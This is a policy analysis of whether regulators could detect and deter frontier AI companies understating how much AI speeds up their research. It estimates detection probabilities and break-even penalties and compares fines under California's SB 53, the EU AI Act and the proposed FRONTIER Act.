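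Researchers can also study a developer's public code. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long engineers without AI would have taken to do the work in the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It treated the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. Researchers can use an upper limit to show that a company has exaggerated its speedup, but not that it has understated it.

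Todd also looked at revenue and compute prices. Anthropic's revenue was growing faster, and compute prices might have been rising, as they would if better algorithms made each chip more valuable. Growing customer demand for AI can also cause both changes. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress.

Outsiders will suspect that a reported speedup is understated only if they expected a higher one. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. If Anthropic had reported 1.3× before METR's investigation, many well-informed people would have found that plausible.

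Statements to investors give the regulator something firmer to compare with the report. Anthropic's share-sale filing warned that dramatic acceleration, which the company defines as a doubling, might be imminent. After that warning, a reported speedup of 1.2× would have been hard to explain, but 1.8× would have raised no questions. Lawyers word these statements to stay true across a wide range of outcomes, so comparing them with the report is more likely to expose a large lie than a moderate one.

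People who leave a developer can reveal what its managers believed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation shows that some employees will give up their jobs and criticize a developer publicly. But only an employee who knew both the reported figure and the one management believed could expose a false report, and few employees would see a confidential filing.

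The most promising outside check would be evaluators who work inside the company. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. In a November statement quoted by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish still described them as part of a commitment and did not say that any had started. METR's eleven weeks at the company were a separate project.

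Embedded evaluators might see planning documents and hear the arguments about which figure to report, both of which an occasional inspector would probably miss. But they would make detection more likely only if they could tell the regulator about a false figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Evaluators that need a company's permission to return have some reason to avoid offending it, much like the auditors in Gujarat whom the polluters paid. A law could remove that reason by guaranteeing access.

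### A report of 2× when the truth is 3×

Suppose a developer's true speedup is 3×, and honest, competent estimates of it are equally likely to fall anywhere from 2× to 4×. The developer's managers believe it is 3× but report 2×. An examiner then makes an independent estimate, which also falls between 2× and 4×.

An examiner who estimates a 2.2× speedup will probably accept a developer's report of 2×. One who estimates 3.8× will be suspicious, but can't prove from that estimate alone that the report is false. The developer's lawyers could correctly argue that two careful, honest people may differ by this much.

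The regulator could instead penalize any developer whose report is at least 1× below the examiner's estimate. That rule would catch half of the developers that believed 3× and reported 2×. It would also penalize one in eight honest developers, because their estimates would sometimes be low when the examiner's was high. If one developer in ten lies, about 70% of the penalized developers would be honest. A court would be right to reject that evidence, and fining so many honest developers would also weaken deterrence.

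The calculation assumes that the examiner's errors are unrelated to the developer's. In practice, both would work from the developer's records, so honest estimates might differ by less than the calculation assumes, which would make a large gap stronger evidence of a lie. But if the developer had slanted the records, the examiner's estimate would also be too low.

Internal documents could change the case by showing what the managers believed. For example, an examiner might find a planning document that assumes a speedup of 3× and was approved by the managers who signed the report. An honest developer could also have such a document if it revised its estimate after writing it. If one developer in ten lies, and examiners would find such a document at 60% of lying developers and 5% of honest ones, finding it raises the chance that the developer lied from 10% to 57%. If the examiner's estimate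 also differs from the reported speedup by at least 1×, the chance rises to 84%.

Some internal documents would be better evidence of understatement than others. A message asking which method of calculation would bring the figure down to 2× would be hard to explain innocently. A budget that assumed a new model every four months, when the reported speedup implied one every six, would be useful because the company had committed money based on that assumption. But a single Slack message claiming 3× would prove very little, since in a company with thousands of employees somebody has probably claimed almost every figure.

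Documents could also clear a developer. If its research staff recorded an estimate of 2× before management saw the consequences of reporting a higher figure, the company should not be punished, even if everyone later agreed on 3×. The LIBOR cases suggest that these documents would be decisive only if the law required the developer to report its own best estimate.

### A rough range for the detection probability

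No regulator has tried to catch an understated speedup, so the figures below are judgements rather than measurements. They assume a developer that believes its speedup is 3×, reports 2× for a year, and takes ordinary care not to be caught. The detection probability is the product of the three columns before it.

| Arrangement | Chance of a serious investigation | Chance that it finds direct evidence of what managers believed | Chance of proof and a penalty | Detection probability |
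|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations only when a report looks doubtful | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Yearly examinations of every developer, with compulsory dated staff estimates | 100% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Embedded evaluators who can report to the regulator, compulsory staff estimates and protection for whistleblowers | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

A reasonable range for p is therefore about 5% to 30%. ARI's blueprint would probably fall closer to the lower end, because it neither guarantees an examination nor requires staff to record their estimates first. The upper end is close to Dyck and colleagues' one-third for accounting fraud, and a regulator seems unlikely to do better than that when there is no ledger to check the figure against.

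The first column is the easiest to improve. With about five frontier developers, a regulator could examine them all every year, though it would need people who understand the research. The 50% chance of proof is on the high side if the LIBOR prosecutions are a guide, since British juries acquitted more than half of the defendants. But a regulator seeking a civil fine would usually face a lower standard of proof than a criminal prosecutor.

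The middle column is the most uncertain. If managers settled the figure in conversation and told the research staff what to record, even embedded evaluators might find direct evidence only 20% of the time, and p would fall from 30% to 10%. But an angry employee with a copy of the private forecast could raise p well above 30%.

The range would also change with the size of the lie. A developer that believed its speedup was 4× but reported 1× would have to explain its compute records, staff surveys and probably its statements to investors, so its chance of being caught might approach 50% under the strictest arrangement. If it believed 2.2× and reported 1.9×, that chance would probably be below 5% under any arrangement, because managers could explain the difference as caution or rounding even if an examiner found their private estimate.

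## Whether feasible penalties would outweigh the gain

If the chance of detection is between 5% and 30%, the break-even fine for understating a speedup is roughly 3 to 20 times the developer's gain. Lawmakers have mostly set fines for frontier developers as fixed sums or shares of turnover, neither of which depends on what a developer might gain from a false report.

### Maximum fines for a false report

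California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A speedup figure is not by itself a statement about catastrophic risk, but it might become part of one if a developer cited it to show that its models were too weak to escape human control.

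The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A California Legislature analysis lists two late changes that weakened this part of the bill. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation and count each day a violation continues as a separate violation.

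| Law or bill | Maximum fine | False statements it covers | Would it reach a speedup figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | Statements about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Only as part of such a statement |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Much the same as in California | Only as part of such a statement |
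| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information | Yes, if the European Commission requests it |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | Statements in the public report on a newly deployed model | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | Statements in the developer's report after an outside assessment | Yes, if the Commerce Department requires the figure there |

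Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's. Even if Illinois allowed a fine of $10 million, ten times California's, it would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

The European fine is the largest in the table, and it applies to negligent answers as well as deliberate lies. Negligence is easier to prove, which might raise the detection probability.

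The FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly false statements in section 4(e), which applies only to the public transparency report. Developers would also file a separate, confidential summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. A speedup figure would fit most naturally in this summary, but 4(e) doesn't mention the summary. The government could argue that a false summary doesn't meet section 4's filing requirement, so the developer owes $1 million a day anyway, but a court might not agree. Congress could remove the doubt by extending 4(e) to every report that section 4 requires.

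General criminal law partly fills the gap. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the government. That would cover false statements in a confidential summary, but prosecutors would have to meet the criminal standard of proof, and the LIBOR trials suggest that this is hard when the statement is an estimate.

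Section 5 of the bill has a more promising clause. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, give it access to unredacted records and staff, and file a follow-up report with the Commerce Department within 30 days of each assessment. The department could by regulation require that report to include the speedup, and a material misrepresentation of the figure would then carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. The clause doesn't include the word "knowingly", so the government might not have to prove what the managers believed. The omission would also put honest developers at more risk of a wrongful fine.

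The bill's other penalties would not apply. A developer would pay $10,000 a day for false information in its registration, which covers details such as its address and owners. Anyone who defied an emergency order to stop using or developing a model could be fined $10 million a day, and imprisoned for up to ten years if the defiance was wilful. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set fines of $2 million a day and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

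As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text a week later. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Trahan may advance it without Obernolte. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto.

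The July version would also override the state laws, though Trahan's outline would keep the stricter ones. If Congress replaced California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk with section 4(e), a lie in a confidential summary might become harder to punish than it is now. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The probability of detection would therefore probably not be near 30%, since that estimate was based on employees with evidence being able to come forward safely.

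### What understating would be worth

The gain from understating, G, depends on what the government would do after an honest report. For a sense of scale, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and investors may not agree to the valuation.

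In the first case, the report is confidential and triggers no action, so understating the speedup gives the developer only some protection against leaks and future rules. If a leak has a 5% chance and would cost $200 million, avoiding it is worth $10 million. If reporting a high figure would raise the chance of a later pause by one percentage point, and the pause would cost $14 billion, avoiding that is worth $140 million. The total gain is $150 million, but a developer that trusted the government to keep the report secret and pass no new rules would gain nothing from understating.

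If a high report triggers an audit, a developer that understates its speedup saves the assessor's fees and its own staff's time, perhaps $50 million. An intrusive audit might also slow its research by 5% for three months. If losing all three months of research would cost $14 billion, a 5% slowdown would cost another $700 million.

The cost of a pause is much harder to estimate. At the low end, a three-month pause would waste $2.5 billion on idle chips and staff for a developer with a research budget of $10 billion a year. At the high end, a competitor might take the lead and the developer might lose 5% of its value, which is $70 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. A loss of 1% would be $14 billion.

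| What a high report triggers | Gain from understating | Break-even fine at p = 5% | Break-even fine at p = 10% | Break-even fine at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Up to $150 million | Up to $3 billion | Up to $1.5 billion | Up to $500 million |
| An audit | $50 million to $750 million | $1 billion to $15 billion | $500 million to $7.5 billion | $170 million to $2.5 billion |
| A three-month pause (low estimate) | $2.5 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion | $8 billion |
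| A three-month pause (1% of value) | $14 billion | $280 billion | $140 billion | $47 billion |
| A three-month pause (5% of value) | $70 billion | $1.4 trillion | $700 billion | $233 billion |

These are rough guesses, and the pause figures assume that a pause is certain if the developer is honest and impossible if it lies. If an honest report raised the chance of a pause from 10% to 40%, lying would be worth 30% of the amounts in the table, or about $4 billion in the 1% case.

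The three months are realistic for the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Department suspend a model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, then for 90 days at a time with a renewable final order. But the department would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does, and a high speedup alone would not be enough. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues more generally that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

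### Comparing the fines with the gain

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. A developer that gained $14 billion would have to pay that fine for 38 years to give it all back, even if detection were certain. The European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $2.1 billion for a developer with turnover of $70 billion, also far below $14 billion.

Even $2.1 billion is probably too high an estimate of the maximum fine. The $70 billion in recurring revenue is the latest month or quarter scaled up to a year, while Article 101 bases the maximum on turnover in the previous financial year. If a fast-growing developer had turnover of $20 billion that year, its maximum fine would be $600 million.

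The next table shows the largest gain that each penalty could deter. It includes two larger fines from outside AI law. European competition law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, and BP agreed in 2015 to pay more than $20 billion over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

| Penalty | Amount | Largest gain deterred at p = 10% | Largest gain deterred at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
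| One year at $1 million a day | $365 million | $37 million | $110 million |
| 3% of $70 billion turnover | $2.1 billion | $210 million | $630 million |
| 10% of $70 billion turnover | $7 billion | $700 million | $2.1 billion |
| A settlement on the scale of BP's | $20 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |

Fines of this size could deter some lies. The European maximum could deter a developer from lying to avoid an ordinary audit, and at a 30% detection probability it would cover almost the whole range of gains in that row. A fine of $1 million a day for a year could deter a lie about a report that triggers nothing, provided the developer worried little about future rules. But even a fine as large as BP's would not deter a developer from lying to avoid a pause that would cost it 1% of its value.

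A fine could instead grow with the gain. American courts can already fine a company convicted of a federal crime up to twice what it gained from the offence. With F = 2G, the expected penalty is 2pG, which is smaller than G whenever the detection probability p is below 50%, whatever the size of the gain. At a detection probability of 10%, the law would have to allow a fine of ten times the gain for the expected penalty to match it, and prosecutors would have to prove in court how much the developer had gained from the lie.

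### Limits on a larger fine

A fine also can't exceed what the company has, so at a detection probability of 10%, no fine could deter a lie worth more than 10% of the company.

In practice the limit is much lower, because an AI developer's value lies mostly in expected future profits, which could vanish in a bankruptcy. If a court could collect only a tenth of the valuation, a fine with a 10% chance of detection could deter a lie only if the company gained no more than 1% of its valuation, or $14 billion, from it. The law professor John Coffee called this problem the deterrence trap in 1981. He proposed letting companies pay in newly issued shares, which would give the government part of the future profits without using the company's cash. A share fine could raise the collectible amount well above a tenth, but it would make the government a large shareholder in a company it regulates.

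Courts may reject a fine far smaller than the company's assets. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a failure to report. A traveller had not declared that he was taking $357,144 in cash out of the country, and the government tried to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled that this would be grossly disproportionate to the offence, partly because he had deprived the government only of information.

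A developer facing a $140 billion fine for one wrong number could use the same argument. The government could answer that a warning about dangerously fast research is worth far more than knowing about a suitcase of cash. Courts also haven't settled whether the ban on excessive fines protects companies. Still, the break-even formula multiplies the gain to make up for liars who aren't caught, whereas the Court compared the penalty with the gravity of the defendant's own offence. A fine of ten times the gain would be hard to defend under the Court's test unless the lie had done great harm.

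Delay weakens a fine even more when a company is growing quickly. A $14 billion fine is 1% of the value of a company worth $1.4 trillion. If that value doubles every year and the fine arrives after three years, the fine is about an eighth of 1% of the company's value. Daily fines partly offset this, because they keep growing until someone discovers the lie. If a false report counted as a continuing violation for five years, the total would be about $1.8 billion. But a court might decide that the violation occurred only on the day the developer filed the report.

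Even a lawful and collectible fine works only if the government would impose it. Frontier developers are few, and the US government sees them as important in its competition with China. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump "has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry". The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In November, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned during a scandal and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the company's board. A developer might reasonably expect similar protection from a fine that threatened its survival.

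But the same administration has been willing to hurt an AI developer. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. So the government's reluctance is selective. Its willingness to punish some developers won't do much to deter understatement if developers expect punishment for falling out of favour whether or not they tell the truth.

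### If the prize is larger than the company

The calculations so far measure the gain against the developer's present value, but the people who run these companies may think much more is at stake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by AP, refers to the companies' "$10 trillion mission to create superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Suppose a developer believes that avoiding a pause would raise its chance of winning this prize from 20% to 25%. The gain is then $500 billion, and at a detection probability of 10% the break-even fine is $5 trillion, which no company could pay.

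A fine would also arrive too late in such a race. By then, a developer that had won might be too rich and too important for any government to punish, and one that had lost might have nothing left to pay with. Even a penalty that looked enormous on the day of filing would therefore have little effect on the developer's decision whether to understate its speedup.

A developer's leaders might understate their speedup to protect the public rather than out of greed. They might sincerely believe that a less careful competitor would take the lead during a pause and build something dangerous, and might accept a ruinous fine to prevent that. This seems the most troubling case, because such people could be otherwise scrupulous and would find it easy to persuade their colleagues.

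But a developer that lies about its speedup gains only the difference the lie makes, not the whole prize, and that difference could be small. The government might order the pause anyway after a serious incident or a run of startling benchmark scores. It might also pause every frontier developer at once, so that none lost ground to a domestic competitor. The $10 trillion figure is also a round number from a warning about extinction, not an estimate of what one company could earn.

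Developers also have little to avoid by lying at present, because none of the laws and bills in the first table imposes a pause when a speedup is high. Most developers considering a false figure today would therefore be in the first row of the table of gains, or perhaps the second. But the government will eventually want to act on the reports. The models of self-reporting imply that the more it asks of developers that admit a high speedup, the more it must be able to punish those that hide one.

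A developer also has reason to be honest because it will deal with the government again. Suppose a reputation for truthful reports brings it lighter oversight and public contracts worth $2 billion a year, and it would lose both for ten years if it were proven to have lied. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth about $12 billion today. With a 10% chance of detection, it adds $1.2 billion to the expected penalty, more than three times what a year of daily fines would add even if detection were certain. That would be enough to stop a developer from lying to avoid an audit.

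This only works if the developer cares about the next ten years. Lying is most attractive to a developer that expects the race to be over in two, and a good reputation is worth less to that developer. It would value the relationship at about $3.5 billion, and its expected loss would fall to $350 million.

### Pauses, contracts and prison

Penalties other than fines change different parts of the calculation. If detection leads to any other losses that the developer values at S in money, the earlier condition for deterrence becomes p(F + S) ≥ (1 − ap)G, where a is still the share of the gain that detection takes away.

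An injunction to correct the report and start the delayed pause would take away some of the developer's gain from understating its speedup. If it took away half of a $14 billion gain, the break-even fine at a 10% chance of detection would fall only from $140 billion to $133 billion.

A court or regulator could instead impose a longer pause as punishment. If a lie avoids a three-month pause and the detection probability is 10%, a 30-month pause would make the lie unprofitable on average. At 30% detection, ten months would be enough. The government wouldn't have to collect any money or know what a month of research is worth, because the penalty and the gain are both in months.

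The 30-month figure assumes that the months are equally valuable. If the next few months matter twice as much as those two years later, the pause would have to last 60 months. Even a 30-month pause would probably destroy a frontier developer, so it has the same limit as a fine of the company's entire value and would meet the same political reluctance. Shorter pauses are more credible, and Anthropic's three-week suspension in June shows that the American government can already impose one. But the FRONTIER Act would not permit a punitive pause, because it requires the government to lift an emergency order once the imminent risk has gone, and its injunctions only enforce compliance.

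Losing government contracts adds to S. The government can refuse to buy from a company on weaker evidence than it needs to win a trial, so a lie may be more likely to lead to a ban than to a fine. Honest developers may also be penalized more often. Formal bans on federal contractors normally last up to three years. If a three-year ban cost a developer $1 billion in profit each year, a 30% chance of one would deter a lie worth up to about $900 million. That is more than a developer would gain by avoiding an audit, but less than it would gain by avoiding a pause. The Pentagon banned Anthropic, yet METR found that the company's rate of progress had doubled in the same year.

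Prison works differently because it applies to the person who decides whether to sign. The company could compensate him for a fine, but it couldn't serve his sentence. Suppose a lie raises the company's value by 1%. An executive with all his wealth in its shares becomes 1% richer, however much of the company he owns. If the criminal standard of proof cut the detection probability from 10% to 3%, he would be accepting a 3% chance of prison to become 1% richer. Most rich people would probably refuse, even though the company would gain $14 billion.

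Requiring the chief executive's signature has a precedent in financial reporting. Since 2002, chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and a wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. The FRONTIER Act requires the outside assessor to sign its report but doesn't require any executive to sign the developer's. Without a named signatory, several managers could each claim that someone else had chosen the figure. A signature from the chief executive would prevent that, especially if he or she also had to confirm reading the research staff's estimate.

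The threat of prison would deter an executive less if the company's survival depended on the lie, since telling the truth might then cause the executive to lose nearly everything. It might also fail to deter leaders who thought they were protecting the world from a worse competitor. But executives could seldom keep the true estimate to themselves. The researchers who prepared it and the lawyers who reviewed the filing could also be prosecuted for knowingly helping with a false report, and most of them would own too little of the company for a small rise in its share price to justify that risk.
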